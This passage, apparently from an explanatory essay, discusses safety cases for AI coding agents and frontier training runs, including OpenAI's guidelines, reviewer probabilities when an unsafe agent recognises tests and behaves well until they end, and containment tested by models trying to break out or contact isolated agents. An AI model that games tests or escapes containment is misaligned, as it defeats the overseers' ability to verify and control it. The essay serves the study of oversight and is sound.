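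Reviewers should also ask whether an unsafe agent would have produced the same evidence. Suppose a reviewer initially gives the agent an even chance of being safe, and a safe agent would always pass the tests while an unsafe one would pass only 5% of the time. After a pass, the reviewer should be 95% confident that the agent is safe. If half of the unsafe agents would recognise the test and behave well until it ended, an unsafe agent would pass 52.5% of the time, and a pass would justify only 66% confidence.

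A better argument might avoid the statistics. People sometimes fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the strongest answer is that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material, rather than an estimate that such an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, the company could run the coding agent on a separate computer that holds only one project's files. The claim would then depend mainly on whether the agent can break out of that computer, which is a narrower question than how it will behave in every possible task. After the events of 2026, the company couldn't just assume that the agent is unable to break out.

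### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to models still in training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that these cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft and reactors, because each more capable generation of models brings new complexity.

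OpenAI's guidelines cover what the model learns to do, how well its environment contains it, and how people monitor it. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning and not to the model's later use. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, set limits that block further progress, and keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.

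Several of OpenAI's procedures resemble what Bloomfield and Rushby recommended. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a colleague must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the case. But the dissenter and the senior reviewers work for OpenAI, so they share some of its blind spots and its interest in finishing the run.

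thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doesn't think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is the reliance on enumerating risks, since any list can omit the one that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aircraft accidents supports this, because the fatal errors came from hazards that engineers missed or misjudged. Monitoring is only a partial remedy. An automatic pause doesn't require anyone to have predicted the cause of an alert, but the guidelines ask for monitors that catch known kinds of misbehaviour.

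A list can still be useful before it is complete, because a reviewer can check whether the company did what it promised. thezvi also suggests treating an attempt as an incident even if something stopped it. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a company that counts attempts will have about 100 times as many events to study as one that counts only successes. Researchers did something similar for ACAS X when they counted near misses instead of collisions.

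OpenAI's reason for expecting less rigour is valid but limited. The NRC judges a frozen program, but a model in training changes continually, so the evidence in its safety case always comes from an earlier version. The o3 study found that misbehaviour could change greatly between the end of one training stage and the released model. Such changes are a reason to renew the safety case often and to state in advance which findings would cancel it. The guidelines partly cover this by requiring a plan to pause all affected training if, for example, someone discovers a security flaw that undermines the case.

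By November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which slowed its releases. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their environments or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This tests containment against the abilities of current models, which is more relevant than testing it with an older model. If containment holds, concluding that it will also hold for the next, more capable model is again an extrapolation.
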